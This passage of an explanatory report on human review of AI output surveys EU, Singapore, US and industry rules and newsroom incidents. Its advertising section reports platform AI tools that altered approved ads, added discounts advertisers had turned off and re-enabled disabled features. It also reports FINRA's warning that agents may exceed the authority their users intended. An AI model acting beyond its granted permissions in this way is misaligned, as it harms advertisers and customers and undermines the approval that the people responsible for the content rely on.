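The Omnibus also relaxed the duty to train staff. Companies previously had to aim for sufficient AI literacy, and now they only have to take measures that support its development. A company that relies on reviewers will usually need to do more.

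### How review removes a label

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Its fourth paragraph requires deployers to disclose that AI generated or altered a text if they publish the text to inform the public on a matter of public interest. Disclosure is not required if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it.

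In its guidelines on Article 50, the European Commission (2026) interprets "public interest" broadly, to include consumer safety, public health and financial developments as well as politics. Text counts as published if it is available to a fairly large, open-ended group of readers, so private letters and internal memos don't count. Advertisements and product descriptions normally fall outside the duty, unless they make claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. The guidelines are not binding but will probably influence enforcement.

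Applied to the appliance company, the guidelines suggest this:

| Unreviewed AI text | Label needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Kettle description with size and wattage | No | Ordinary product description |
| Refund reply | No | Private correspondence |
| Web page crediting an air fryer with lowering cholesterol | Probably | Health claim |
| Accident statement on the website | Probably | Consumer safety |
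| Annual report for investors | Yes | The Commission uses such reports as an example |

To avoid the label, the company needs someone with relevant knowledge to examine the substance of the text and, at a minimum, check the facts. It isn't enough to check spelling, to have a second AI system review the text before a quick human read for grammar, or to have an editorial policy that nobody applies to the text. Reviewing a sample of texts would presumably exempt only those in the sample.

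The company must also hold ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, or name someone who does. The Commission wants that party's name and contact details to be easy for readers to find, for instance in a website's terms and conditions.

The exception no longer applies if AI substantively changes the text after sign-off. The agent that reworded the approved accident statement in the earlier example would leave the company with an unlabelled AI text as well as an accidental admission. An AI translation also needs its own review, so an editor's approval of the English statement would not cover the Polish one.

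### What the exception is worth

Because an AI label makes readers more sceptical, as Altay and Gilardi found, avoiding it has a value of its own, which the earlier cost formula left out. If v is what the label would cost the company in lost trust or sales, review pays when

p × d × L + v > c.

Suppose the company publishes an AI-written guide to using its cookers safely, and a mistake in it would cost €500. The reviewer has to know the subject, so the company needs an engineer, who charges €30 to read the guide. With the error and catch rates assumed earlier (2% and 60%), the review saves an average of only €6 in avoided errors, which is less than the fee. If the review also lets the company avoid a label that would cost €40, the benefit rises to €46 and the company should pay the engineer.

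The €40 doesn't depend on how many mistakes the engineer finds. If she caught only about one in seven, as Anthropic's testers did, the review would still be worth about €41. The exception gives companies a reason to pay for review, but only a weak reason to make it good. The Commission insists on substantive review to prevent empty approvals, but an authority can't easily tell from a finished text how carefully somebody read it. A record of the sources the engineer checked and the changes she made would be better evidence than her signature.

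Companies can also show compliance by signing a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission and the EU's AI Board have confirmed as adequate, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026). EduVerse's reproduction of the current *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* puts the maximum fine for breaching most duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The Act doesn't require the company to review anything here. Article 50 would let it publish the accident statement unread, as long as the statement was labelled as AI-generated. That would be a terrible way to address the family of a burned child, but the same freedom is useful in an emergency. A weather service can send out a labelled AI-written storm warning immediately. The appliance company could do the same with an urgent cooker warning, and presumably drop the label once an engineer has checked the text.

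### Pictures and chatbots

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to disclose that a deepfake is AI-generated or altered, even if an editor has approved it. Deepfakes are AI-generated or altered pictures, audio and video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The European Commission includes things that could plausibly exist, so a realistic depiction of an invented customer can be a deepfake.

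Product pictures can be deepfakes too. The Commission's example is an AI image that makes a product look better than it is. A picture of a real kettle in an AI-generated kitchen needs no label if it doesn't mislead anyone about the kettle. A picture that puts a real customer in a kitchen she has never been in probably does need a label, regardless of who approved it. When judging whether a picture is misleading, the company has to consider the audience it can expect, including children and older people, rather than an average viewer.

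An evidently creative or satirical work may carry a more discreet disclosure. A video of mice arguing about cheese needs no disclosure, since nobody would think it real. But a realistic synthetic influencer who only demonstrates a product still needs a full disclosure. The supplier's machine-readable mark isn't enough, because viewers can't see it.

The provider of a chatbot must design it so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A company that has a chatbot built and offers it under its own name can be the provider.

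### Decisions by software alone

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, limits AI autonomy more directly than the AI Act does. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement.

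Such decisions are lawful only when they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. Where a company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still demand that a human intervene, give their own view and contest the result.

If the appliance company's system refuses to let a customer pay for a cooker in instalments, Article 22 probably applies. An ordinary advertisement for the cooker rarely affects anyone enough for the article to apply. Refusing the €85 toaster refund is harder to classify. It is much less serious than refusing credit, but it could count as a legal effect if it denies the customer a statutory right.

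Human review takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR only if the reviewer has real influence over it. Guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. An employee who confirms every refusal just because the system recommends it does not meet that standard. Unlike the AI Act's exception for texts, which depends on expertise and fact-checking, Article 22 also depends on the reviewer's authority to overrule the system.

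The EU's Court of Justice closed another loophole in the rule in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency calculated a score and a bank decided on the loan, so each could say it had not made a solely automated decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A recommendation can therefore count as a decision when the person receiving it almost always follows it.

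In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR, in a bill separate from the AI Omnibus. A company should check the current wording before it automates decisions about customers.

### Singapore's grid and checkpoints

Singapore's 2020 *Model AI Governance Framework* comes closest to a general rule for choosing the human role, though it is only guidance. A company rates how likely a decision is to harm the person or organisation it concerns, and how severe the harm would be, each as low or high. The company then uses the resulting four-cell grid to decide whether a person should make the decision, supervise the system or stay out of the process.

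The framework illustrates this with an online shop that recommends products. A bad recommendation does little harm because the customer can ignore it, so the shop may let the AI make recommendations without human oversight. A doctor who uses AI to help with a diagnosis should still make the decision. Satellite navigation falls between the two, since the system plans the route and the driver can change it.

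The grid doesn't prescribe a role for every cell. It also omits some considerations that the framework lists separately, such as whether the harm is reversible and whether human involvement is feasible. In high-speed trading, for example, nobody could approve each transaction in time.

IMDA's 2026 framework for agents, also voluntary, moves from the decision as a whole to individual steps. It recommends human approval at four kinds of checkpoint:

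- **High stakes:** changing sensitive data, making a final decision in healthcare or law, or taking an action that may create liability.
- **Irreversible actions:** deleting data permanently, paying money or sending communications.
- **Unusual behaviour:** opening a database outside the agent's task, or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
- **Limits set by users:** buying something above an amount that the user has chosen.

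The checkpoint for unusual behaviour can catch mistakes that fixed tiers miss. A €55 refund is within the appliance company's €60 cap, but it deserves review if the customer bought a €20 toaster. If the software compares refunds with purchase prices, nobody has to foresee that particular mistake.

IMDA lets each organisation define its own checkpoints and accepts that people cannot continuously oversee every agent at scale. In one of its case studies, the pharmaceutical company MSD sorts agents into five levels of agency. The lowest levels get a light approval process, the middle ones an impact assessment, and the highest a further technical review. MSD is also building software that enforces its policies while agents run, and will not enable higher levels of autonomy until that software is in place. By default, it confines agents in purchased software to the supplier's own platform. IMDA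 reports no figures on errors before or after these measures.

### NIST's voluntary framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST recommends that organisations define who oversees a system, document how that oversight works, and rank the risks they find. If a system poses unacceptable risks, NIST advises them to stop developing or using it until they can manage those risks.

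NIST sets no risk tiers and lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. It explicitly counts damage to an organisation's reputation as a harm, alongside harm to people and the environment. A tasteless joke about pressure cookers would probably not concern a European market authority, but it fits NIST's definition of harm.

### Whose harm, which unit and which limit

| Rule | Binding? | Whose harm counts | What it classifies | Does it cap autonomy? |
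|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, from December 2027 at the earliest | People whose health, safety or rights are at risk | A system and its intended use | Only for remote biometric identification |
| AI Act, Article 50, public-interest text | Yes, since August 2026 | Readers who could be misled | A published text | No |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, since 2018 | The person the decision concerns | A single decision | Yes, with three exceptions |
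| Singapore, 2020 | No | The person or organisation the decision concerns | A kind of decision | No, it recommends a human role |
| Singapore, 2026 | No | Anyone affected, including the organisation | An action within a task | No, it recommends approvals |
| NIST, 2023 | No | People, organisations and the environment | Whatever the organisation chooses | No |

These differences matter most where several rules cover the same system. X0PA, a recruitment software company described in IMDA's framework, uses agents to assess applicants but requires a human to approve the shortlist and the final selection. Recruiters see the reasons for each ranking and can override it. This follows Singapore's voluntary advice. If an employer in the EU used such a system, the AI Act would classify the system as high risk, and the oversight duties would start in December 2027. Article 22 of the GDPR would already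 apply.

Whether software alone rejected an applicant may then depend on what the recruiter sees. Suppose the system ranks 500 applicants and shows her the best 20, from whom she carefully picks five. She has reviewed those 20, but if she never looked at the other 480, software alone may have rejected them, even though the company's records show human approval at every checkpoint.

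## How do advertisers and newsrooms apply the principle?

Advertisers mostly decide what AI may produce by type of content, while newsrooms decide by task. Both still have a person approve most of what they publish. This protects advertisers less than it used to, because the platforms that sell them ad space now rewrite text and alter pictures after approval.

### What brands keep away from AI

The betting company BetMGM uses generative AI for pictures and video, but not for anything that shows betting odds. Its senior director of creative, Victor Gonzalez, explained the rule to the trade publication Digiday by saying, "You can't hold AI accountable" (Brinsa, 2026, *More Ads Than Answers*).

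Accountability doesn't fully explain the rule, since nobody can hold AI accountable for an ugly picture either. Odds differ from pictures because they are an offer of money in a tightly regulated market. They also change quickly, so an advertisement that was right at noon may be wrong by kick-off. BetMGM could still automate them without a language model by having software copy the current odds into a locked field, as in the toaster promotion.

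Digiday's *The new AI playbook* describes the rules of three smaller consumer brands.

| Company | What AI may produce | What it may not produce | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| BetMGM (betting) | Pictures and video | Anything with odds | Accountability |
| Gozney (pizza ovens) | Internal drafts | Anything customers see | Premium brand with demanding customers |
| Goodwipes (personal care) | New versions of old photo shoots, still pictures of people | Actors who talk to the viewer | Trust in an intimate product |
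| Koia (protein drinks) | Scenes that nobody could film | Actors, so far | Viewers don't feel deceived by obvious fantasy |

BetMGM's rule is mainly about legal risk, while the other three companies' rules protect the brand. The strictest of those three is from Gozney, which sells the most expensive products of the four companies, many of them costing four figures. Its customers take about 30 days to decide, so they have plenty of time to notice a low-quality picture. The rules reflect what managers fear, but none of the four companies reports how often AI content went wrong, so it is unclear whether those fears are justified.

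The hotel company Wyndham limits AI to editing real photographs of its hotels. Brinsa reports that the team makes 15 times as many pictures and videos as before and has cut the time for concepts, production and approval by 75%. The cut could apply to the time per item, in which case the team now spends almost four times as long in total, or to the total time, in which case each item gets a sixtieth of the time it used to get. In the second case, it would be useful to know how much of that time is left for approval.

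### The IAB's test for a label

The Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), an American trade association, has tried to set a common rule for when to tell consumers about AI. The first version of its voluntary framework (IAB, 2026) bases disclosure on whether the use of AI is material, meaning that it could mislead a reasonable consumer about what is authentic, factual or made by a person.

The second version appeared in August 2026. PPC Land, a news site about advertising, lists three criteria for applying the test:

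- **Deception:** could a reasonable consumer be mistaken about what the content is or where it came from?
- **Influence on the purchase:** does AI affect how the product looks, what the advertiser claims it can do, or how popular it seems?
- **Expectations:** does the content go beyond what consumers expect from ordinary production?

The examples show where the IAB draws the line.

| Advertisement | Label? |
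|---|---|
| A shop generates both a sofa and the room around it from a prompt | Yes |
| A real photograph of a supplement bottle has an AI-generated kitchen behind it | No |
| AI removes the safety rigging from a car stunt | No |
| A racing champion's cloned voice narrates a re-created race as if he had recorded it that day | Yes, even with his permission |
| AI writes a product description | No |

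Under the IAB's rule, a realistic picture generated from a prompt needs a label however much a designer edits it afterwards. This conflicts with the IAB's principle that the effect on consumers matters, not the choice of tools. A generated picture of a kettle that is accurate in every detail would need a label, even though it misleads nobody about the kettle. But the rule is valuable because it is easy to apply, unlike the general test. Caroline Giegerich, who led the work at the IAB, told AdExchanger that one document couldn't list every possible use.

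In its announcement of the framework's second version, the IAB (2026) argues against labelling everything because consumers would learn to ignore the labels. PPC Land adds that the framework relies on a New York University study in which disclosing generative AI reduced clicks on an advertisement by 31.5%. The IAB's members buy and sell advertising, so they have an interest in fewer labels. Selective labelling can also mislead consumers, who tend to find unlabelled content more credible when other content carries a label, so an advertiser who wrongly omits a label benefits when others label theirs.

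Advertisers may often omit AI disclosures. Rijo (2026), in *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*, reports on a Resemble AI study of Facebook and Instagram advertisements from 509 brands. Resemble AI sells AI-detection software, and its detector may have flagged some files wrongly. Others may not need a label under the IAB's test.

The IAB framework sets out who must be told about the use of AI, but not who must approve the advertisement. If software assembles an advertisement from several parts and one of them needs a label, the whole advertisement needs one. If the software generates the parts only when someone sees the advertisement, the advertiser must set the labelling rules beforehand. Advertisers in the EU must also label authorised voice clones in ordinary endorsements, which the IAB exempts but the AI Act does not.

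### Advertisements that change after approval

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, offers advertisers AI tools called Advantage+. After an advertiser uploads a finished picture and text, the tools may produce other versions, such as a video or a picture with a new background. Meta shows these to part of the audience to see whether they perform better. Many of these features are on by default, and Hayley Owen of the agency Deutsch compared finding them to a game of Whac-A-Mole in Marketing Brew's *How Meta's AI push is changing ad creation* (2026).

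In June 2026 the outdoor retailer REI ran an Instagram advertisement for a racing bike with handlebars at both ends. According to Thubron, in *REI pulls AI-generated bike ad*, REI said Meta had automatically enrolled it in a tool that altered a photograph from the bike's maker. Amity Rockwell, the real model on the bike, was bewildered to find that AI had altered her face as well. REI apologised and left the programme.

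Anyone who looked at the bike could see the mistake, yet the advertisement ran for about a week. An error like this is easy to catch only if somebody at the company looks at the published version, and REI had no reason to look if it believed its approved photograph was running.

Other changes are harder for customers to spot. SBS's *제품·모델 멋대로 바꾸는 메타 AI 광고 도구*, a Korean news report on an investigation by Business Insider, describes how Meta's tool turned a one-piece nightwear item into a shirt and trousers, so a customer could have ordered something that doesn't exist. A bookstore and other advertisers complained that strange images had replaced the ones they had prepared. Meta's support staff called the bookstore's case a one-off error and recorded its refund request. The agency Common Thread Collective, retelling the same investigation, mentions a marketer who was still waiting for a refund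 weeks after she requested it.

The British clothing brand Snag says Meta's AI-generated versions of its ads made its models thinner and replaced Black models with white women. Its founder, Brie Read, says in *Meta is auto-generating AI ads for its advertisers* (Parisi, 2026) that this happened even though she had opted out of every AI feature she could find. An agency executive in the same article had not seen AI versions run without an advertiser's consent, so the problem may not be universal.

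A changed price could do more harm than a changed picture. *Meta's AI ads included unapproved discounts* (Hutchinson, November 2026) reported that Meta's tools had offered discounts even though the advertisers had turned promotions off. If an ad showed the appliance company's toaster at 20% off, the company would have to honour a discount it never approved or explain to customers why it won't. In the illustrative scheme, an editor must approve any price promotion, but no editor would have seen this one.

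### What control advertisers keep

Meta says advertisers can opt out of AI testing at any time. *Meta's AI push has made its way into ad creative* (Marketing Brew, 2026) quotes an agency whose features came back on after it had disabled them. Meta says that since March 2026 it has saved advertisers' choices for later campaigns. *Agencies disable Meta's AI creative tools* (Gray, 2026) reports that Susan Harangi of Edge Marketing still complained in August that Meta could apply new features to ads already running.

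Advertisers can also ban particular words, such as "free", from AI-written text and compare how the AI versions performed. Another PPC Land article found no documented way to stop AI from changing part of a picture, such as a handlebar.

Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits* that terms making advertisers solely responsible for these edits took effect on 30 October 2026. Asked about the AI's mistakes, a Meta spokesperson told Business Insider that advertisers must review what it produces, according to AdExchanger's *Meta's Slop Problem; What's A Media Buyer To Do?*. At 30 seconds per advertisement, an agency with 2,000 live advertisements would need almost 17 hours to review them all, and a new version could appear as soon as it had finished.

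OpenAI has gone further with the advertisements in ChatGPT. From the same day, it turned on a feature that rewrites headlines, translates text and adapts an advertisement to the user's conversation. Some versions are created only during that conversation, so nobody can approve them beforehand. Advertisers can opt out for a whole account or a single campaign, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads Enabling Creative Enhancements*.

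The campaign-level setting is the useful one for a company with risk tiers. The appliance company could leave rewriting on for kettles and turn it off for pressure cookers, price promotions and any campaign that features a real customer. It should then review a sample of live advertisements every day, since Meta's history suggests that an opt-out is worth checking. Platforms earn money when an advertisement attracts clicks, even if it describes the wrong product, so their interests differ from the company's.

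### Is approval the wrong job for people?

In AdNews' *Why human-in-the-loop is the wrong way to think about AI marketing* (2026), Jamie Domenici, the marketing chief of the software company Klaviyo, argues that companies give people the wrong task when they have them approve AI's work at the end of the process. She says this made sense when AI drafted a subject line, but a single prompt can now produce a whole campaign, including its audience, timing and channels, and no team can read everything line by line. She would have people act like an orchestra conductor, setting the direction and noticing when something technically correct still feels wrong.

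Klaviyo sells marketing automation, so it gains when customers stop worrying about approvals. Domenici also gives no figures. But her point about volume is reasonable, and the evidence on tired reviewers supports it more strongly than she claims.

Her alternative would not have helped REI, because the strategy was fine and the fault was in one picture that somebody had to check. The volume problem also doesn't apply to the top tier, where specialists have time to read the few texts.

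Another vendor, Braze, describes a more practical division of work. Its technology chief, Jon Hyman, told Mills in *The Creative Risk of AI-Powered Marketing* that marketers should set limits before a campaign starts, such as how often the system may contact a customer and what counts as an acceptable message. Braze's software then checks facts such as whether the links work and whether the settings match the brief, while people judge creative quality and whether the campaign suits the brand. This is also a sales pitch, but it gives software and people the checks that each has a chance of doing well. A company would still need someone to approve the few messages that could injure somebody or commit it to a large payment.

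### Why the AP could automate earnings stories

The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, began automating its reports on company earnings in July 2014. Its journalists had been writing about 300 a quarter. With software from Automated Insights, the AP soon published about 3,000.

The software took figures such as profit and revenue from a data supplier, Zacks Investment Research, and used fixed rules to put them into sentences. If profit was higher than analysts had forecast, for example, it chose a sentence that said so. It was not a language model and could not make up a figure that wasn't in the data.

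At first, editors read every automated story and reported mistakes to the developers. The Verge reported in January 2015 that the stories had run without human intervention since October, and that the AP was finding fewer errors in them than in the earlier stories written by people. The agency gave the software more autonomy after watching it work, much as Zheng and colleagues recommend for ExxonMobil's systems.

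Investors may trade on an earnings report, so the stakes weren't especially low. Automation still made sense because the error rate was low and the AP could measure it. At 3,000 stories a quarter, the agency could gather enough evidence of that rate within months. No newspaper publishes enough investigations to do the same for them.

Fixed rules fail in situations they don't cover. In July 2015 an automated AP story reported that Netflix's share price had fallen 71% since the start of the year. The shares had more than doubled in value, but Netflix had just split each one into seven. A share that doubles and then splits into seven trades at two-sevenths of its old price, which looks like a fall of 71%. The data were correct, but the software had no rule for splits. Without one, it could have made the same mistake about every company that split its shares.

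### The missing check at CNET, Apple and the Sun-Times

The technology site CNET began publishing AI-written explanations of personal finance in November 2022. In one article, CNET told readers that $10,000 in a savings account at 3% interest would earn $10,300 in the first year, when it would earn $300. After the website Futurism drew attention to the articles, CNET reviewed all 77 and corrected 41. Many corrections were minor, but some articles contained phrases that were not original.

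CNET had told readers that an editor reviewed each article, but the review did not include redoing the calculations or comparing the text with existing articles. An editor who reads for style will pass the savings example because the sentence reads well. The AP's software would have taken the interest from a table or calculated it with a fixed formula, whereas CNET's system wrote the number as part of the prose.

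Apple's iPhones summarised several news notifications at once, and nobody checked the summaries against the headlines before they appeared. In December 2024, one summary appeared under the BBC's name with the false claim that the man accused of killing an American insurance executive had shot himself. The BBC had not reported this, and it complained. Apple suspended the summaries for news apps in January 2025.

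No staff could have read the millions of summaries that phones produce. Apple eventually withdrew the feature from one kind of content, which it could have done at the start. A platform had changed the BBC's approved words and left the BBC's name on them, as happened to REI. Google may do the same to other publishers. The journalism magazine CJR (2026) reports that Google has experimented with rewriting news headlines in its search results.

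In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list of 15 books, ten of which did not exist. A freelance writer had used AI for the list and had not checked the result. He had written it for King Features, a company that sells ready-made material to newspapers, and the *Sun-Times* included it in a supplement that its editors hadn't reviewed.

The reading list attributed invented novels to real authors, including Isabel Allende and Andy Weir. Readers who tried to buy one learned that the newspaper hadn't checked its own pages. Looking up the fifteen titles in a library catalogue might take 15 minutes, but each party could assume that another had done it. That assumption was probably easier to make because a reading list seems harmless compared with a crime report.

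### Three newsroom policies

The AP, *The New York Times* and the BBC have all set rules for generative AI, and the rules depend mainly on the task.

All three have used AI for transcription, where a journalist can check a doubtful quotation against the recording. *New York Times* reporters have searched hundreds of hours of recordings this way. The BBC has tried turning football radio commentary into text for its live pages.

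Translation needs more supervision because most readers can't compare the result with the original. The AP publishes Spanish articles with a note that an AP editor translated them with the help of a generative AI tool. The BBC has also tested AI translation.

*The New York Times* allows AI to summarise its articles and suggest headlines for search engines, according to internal guidance that Semafor reported in February 2025. In June 2025 the BBC announced a trial of short AI summaries, which a journalist checks before publication. A summary is easier to verify than a new article because the editor can compare it with the original.

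The rules for original reporting are much stricter. In its August 2023 standards, the AP told staff not to use generative AI to create publishable content and to treat its output as unvetted source material. *The New York Times*' guidance prohibited staff from using AI to draft or substantially revise an article. The BBC's guidance barred using generative AI to directly create news unless there was a specific editorial justification.

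The three organisations permit some tasks, prohibit others and require a person to check whatever the AI produces, but none of them sorts stories into numbered risk tiers. The BBC comes closest to a graded system because it asks for human oversight suited to how staff use the AI. The main exception to human review is the AP's earnings stories, which are generated by fixed rules instead of a language model.

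Newsrooms have some reason to review everything. They often can't tell beforehand which story will prove sensitive, and in the EU, proper editorial review also removes the need to label AI-written news. But an editor who must check every search headline has less attention left for a translated quotation from a court hearing. A rule that editors review everything also has to cover content the newspaper buys, or a supplement like the one in Chicago can reach readers without an editor ever opening it.

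## How do finance, medicine and law apply the principle?

American brokers, drug companies and lawyers were sorting their texts by risk before language models could write them. Most of their rules make a particular person or firm responsible for the text, which works equally well when AI has written it. The risk thresholds suit AI less well because the people who set them assumed that writing takes time.

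### Finance: 25 readers in 30 days

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the self-regulatory body for American brokerage firms. Its *2210. Communications with the Public* sorts written communications into three categories, mainly by who receives them.

| Category | Audience | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Retail communication | More than 25 retail investors within 30 days | A registered principal, a supervisor qualified for that role, approves each one before use |
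| Correspondence | At most 25 retail investors within 30 days | The firm supervises and reviews it, but need not approve each item first |
| Institutional communication | Only institutions, such as government bodies and large pension plans | A principal reviews it under the firm's own procedures, which may allow release before review |

Every communication must be fair and balanced. Retail communications need no prior approval if they appear in an interactive online forum, or if they neither recommend an investment nor promote the firm's products or services.

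Counting readers is a simple way to measure reach, but it doesn't measure stakes well. Under Rule 2210, a principal must approve an advertisement for a $50 account in advance if 26 people can see it. A letter advising one retired couple to move $800,000 doesn't need that approval because it is correspondence. This gap is less serious than it looks because other rules govern the advice itself.

An AI system can also write 10,000 different letters in an afternoon. If each counts as a separate communication to one customer, all of them are correspondence, and a system that misreads a fee table could repeat the mistake in every letter before a principal has seen any of them. FINRA has said that a chatbot's messages can fall into any of the three categories, depending on their nature.

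FINRA also examines some communications itself. For one year, a new firm must file anything it publishes in public media for retail investors at least ten business days before first use. Firms normally file advertisements for particular investment funds within ten business days after first use. If a firm departs from the standards, FINRA can order it to file in advance again. A firm doesn't have to refile a template if it only updates the statistics.

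### FINRA's proposal to end universal approval

FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) proposes to let each firm decide which retail communications need a principal's approval before use. Firms would have to weigh eight factors:

- how complex the product is and how well the firm knows it
- the qualifications of whoever prepared or endorsed the text
- whether it recommends an investment or promotes the firm's own products
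- whether it promotes another company's products
- whether it seems tailored to a particular person or audience
- whether it contains performance data, rankings or comparisons
- how the firm distributes it
- whether earlier reviews found problems with the firm's or the employee's communications

These resemble the factors for content tiers described earlier, with the writer's record added. A firm could continue to approve every text. If it released some without approval, it would have to train its staff, monitor what they publish and keep evidence of both.

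AI is one of FINRA's main reasons for the proposal. Firms find it hard to apply the approval rule to AI-generated texts because AI produces so many so quickly, and because the required check depends on how widely a text spreads and what it promotes. FINRA would let firms consider the experience of the people who supervise and validate the AI tool. It holds firms responsible for their communications whether a person or a machine wrote them.

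FINRA's proposal to change Rule 2210 is not in force. The comment period ended in September 2026, and any change would need a separate filing and approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), according to Mondaq's *FINRA Proposes Risk-Based Overhaul Of Rule 2210 Communications Review* (2026). For now, a principal must still approve an AI-written advertisement for retail investors.

The SEC has already approved a narrower change, which will let brokers show investors projected returns if they have procedures for sending the projections only to people with the money and expertise to understand the limits, according to National Law Review's *SEC Approves FINRA Rule 2210 Amendment Allowing Projected Performance and Targeted Returns* (2026). A firm that let an AI system write such projections would therefore have to control who receives them as carefully as it controls the text.

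### What principals let through

FINRA's notice contains unusually good data for 2023 to 2025 on communications that a qualified person had already approved, since a principal must approve each one before the firm files it.

| Filings | Number | Noncompliant |
|---|---|---|
| Filed after first use | 172,898 | 10% |
| Filed before first use | 4,501 | 24% |
| Of these, from firms in their first year | 1,295 | 69% |
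| Of these, fund advertisements with the firm's own rankings or comparisons | 1,315 | 13% |

About 17,000 of the communications filed after use broke the content standards even though a principal had approved them. That fits the evidence on reviewer error, but we can't calculate the share of faulty drafts that principals caught, because nobody counted the ones they stopped. Some of the faults may have been minor.

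First-year firms account for 889 of the roughly 1,080 noncompliant filings made before use. This record supports extra checks on new firms, which FINRA wants to strengthen. The year of extra checks currently starts when a firm becomes a member, but new firms that file anything first do so an average of 111 business days (more than five months) later. Under the proposal, the year would start with the first filing.

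FINRA would relax the rule for fund advertisements that contain the firm's own rankings, letting firms file them after use like other fund advertisements. It calls their 13% noncompliance rate relatively low. The rate is low compared with 24%, but higher than the 10% for communications that firms already file after use. At the 2025 average review time of 15 business days, a misleading ranking filed on the last permitted day could circulate for five weeks before FINRA objected. Advance filing also delays accurate advertisements, which waited an average of 17 business days in 2025.

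### AI agents at brokers and banks

FINRA has set no autonomy limit for AI agents. FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its 2026 oversight report, warns that agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority their users intended, or take so many steps that nobody can trace how they reached an outcome. It asks firms to consider where a person should be in the loop and how to restrict what an agent can do. FINRA's *Types of AI Agents* (2026) states that it creates no new requirements. Steve Randich, FINRA's technology chief, similarly told a conference in New York that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI", according to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*.

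American bank regulators have excluded generative and agentic AI from their main guidance on models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced 2011 guidance on how banks should test and control the models they use. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) quotes the passage that calls generative and agentic AI "novel and rapidly evolving" and excludes both. SR 26-2 therefore covers a conventional credit-scoring model, but not an agent that writes to the borrower and changes the loan record.

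The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that banks' general duties of risk management and governance still apply to the excluded systems. The *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* attached to SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, partly filled the gap in November 2026 with a framework for generative and agentic AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence" (OCC, 2026). The framework includes illustrative risk tiers. *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), from the law firm Mayer Brown, describes it as a graduated model in which oversight increases with the possible consequences. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) lists controls to consider, including human approval for consequential decisions and procedures for suspending a system and reversing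 harmful actions. However, the framework is for examiners and imposes no new requirements on banks.

### A bank system that drafts but does not decide

Private banks have to establish where a rich client's money came from, because it may be the proceeds of crime. At Bank of Singapore, a subsidiary of OCBC, client managers and compliance staff record the money's origin in a source-of-wealth memo. An AI system now writes the first draft, according to IMDA.

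The system reads documents such as tax filings, company reports, property papers and dividend statements. Separate agents extract the figures, draft a memo using the bank's guidelines and benchmarks, and check it. They run only when a set workflow triggers them. People review the work after the system has assessed the documents and again at the end. The system may not accept a client or make a credit or risk decision.

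The early review is valuable because a reviewer who sees only the finished memo may not notice a missing document. Suppose a client says he made $4 million by selling a house, and the system overlooks a $3 million mortgage on it. The memo will read well and the arithmetic will be right, but only someone who opens the property papers will see that the sale left him with $1 million.

OCBC wanted more consistent memos and less manual work, but IMDA gives no figures for consistency, workload or errors. Keeping the decision with people limits the harm only if they sometimes disagree with the draft. A recommendation that staff nearly always follow can amount to a decision, as the SCHUFA ruling showed for credit scores in the EU.

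### Medicine: three reviewers for an advertisement

Drug companies usually put promotional material through medical, legal and regulatory review. A medical reviewer compares each claim with the studies, a lawyer looks for liability, and a regulatory specialist checks that the text keeps to the uses and risks on the drug's approved label. This review process is the industry's own practice, and companies often shorten it for material assembled from claims the reviewers have already cleared.

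A company must normally submit promotional material for a prescription drug to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), with Form 2253, when it first uses the material. The FDA can object afterwards, but it doesn't approve ordinary advertisements in advance.

The timing rules are stricter for drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA grants on early evidence such as shrinking tumours, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. While the FDA is still reviewing the drug, the company must submit the promotional material it plans to use in the first 120 days after approval. After those 120 days, it must submit new material at least 30 days before using it. The FDA can lift this requirement once it is no longer necessary for safe and effective use of the drug.

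An advertisement that names a drug without saying what it treats does not have to state the drug's risks, unless the drug carries a boxed warning, the most serious kind. If an AI system personalises such an advertisement by adding "for your migraine", the advertisement makes a claim about treatment and lacks the risk information it now needs. A drug company that lets software rewrite approved material therefore has to check the result against the conditions that applied to the original, and any new claim needs a new review.

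### The international grid for medical software

In 2014, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national authorities, published a risk grid for software that helps diagnose or treat patients. The grid assigns software to a category based on the seriousness of the patient's condition and the role of the software's output. Category IV has the greatest potential impact on patients.

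| Patient's condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives the next step | Output informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Not serious | II | I | I |

Software that reads brain scans to determine the treatment of an acute stroke is in category IV. If it only moved urgent scans to the front of the queue, it would be in category III, because it would drive the next step. A program that summarised treatment options would be in category II, because it would inform the doctor.

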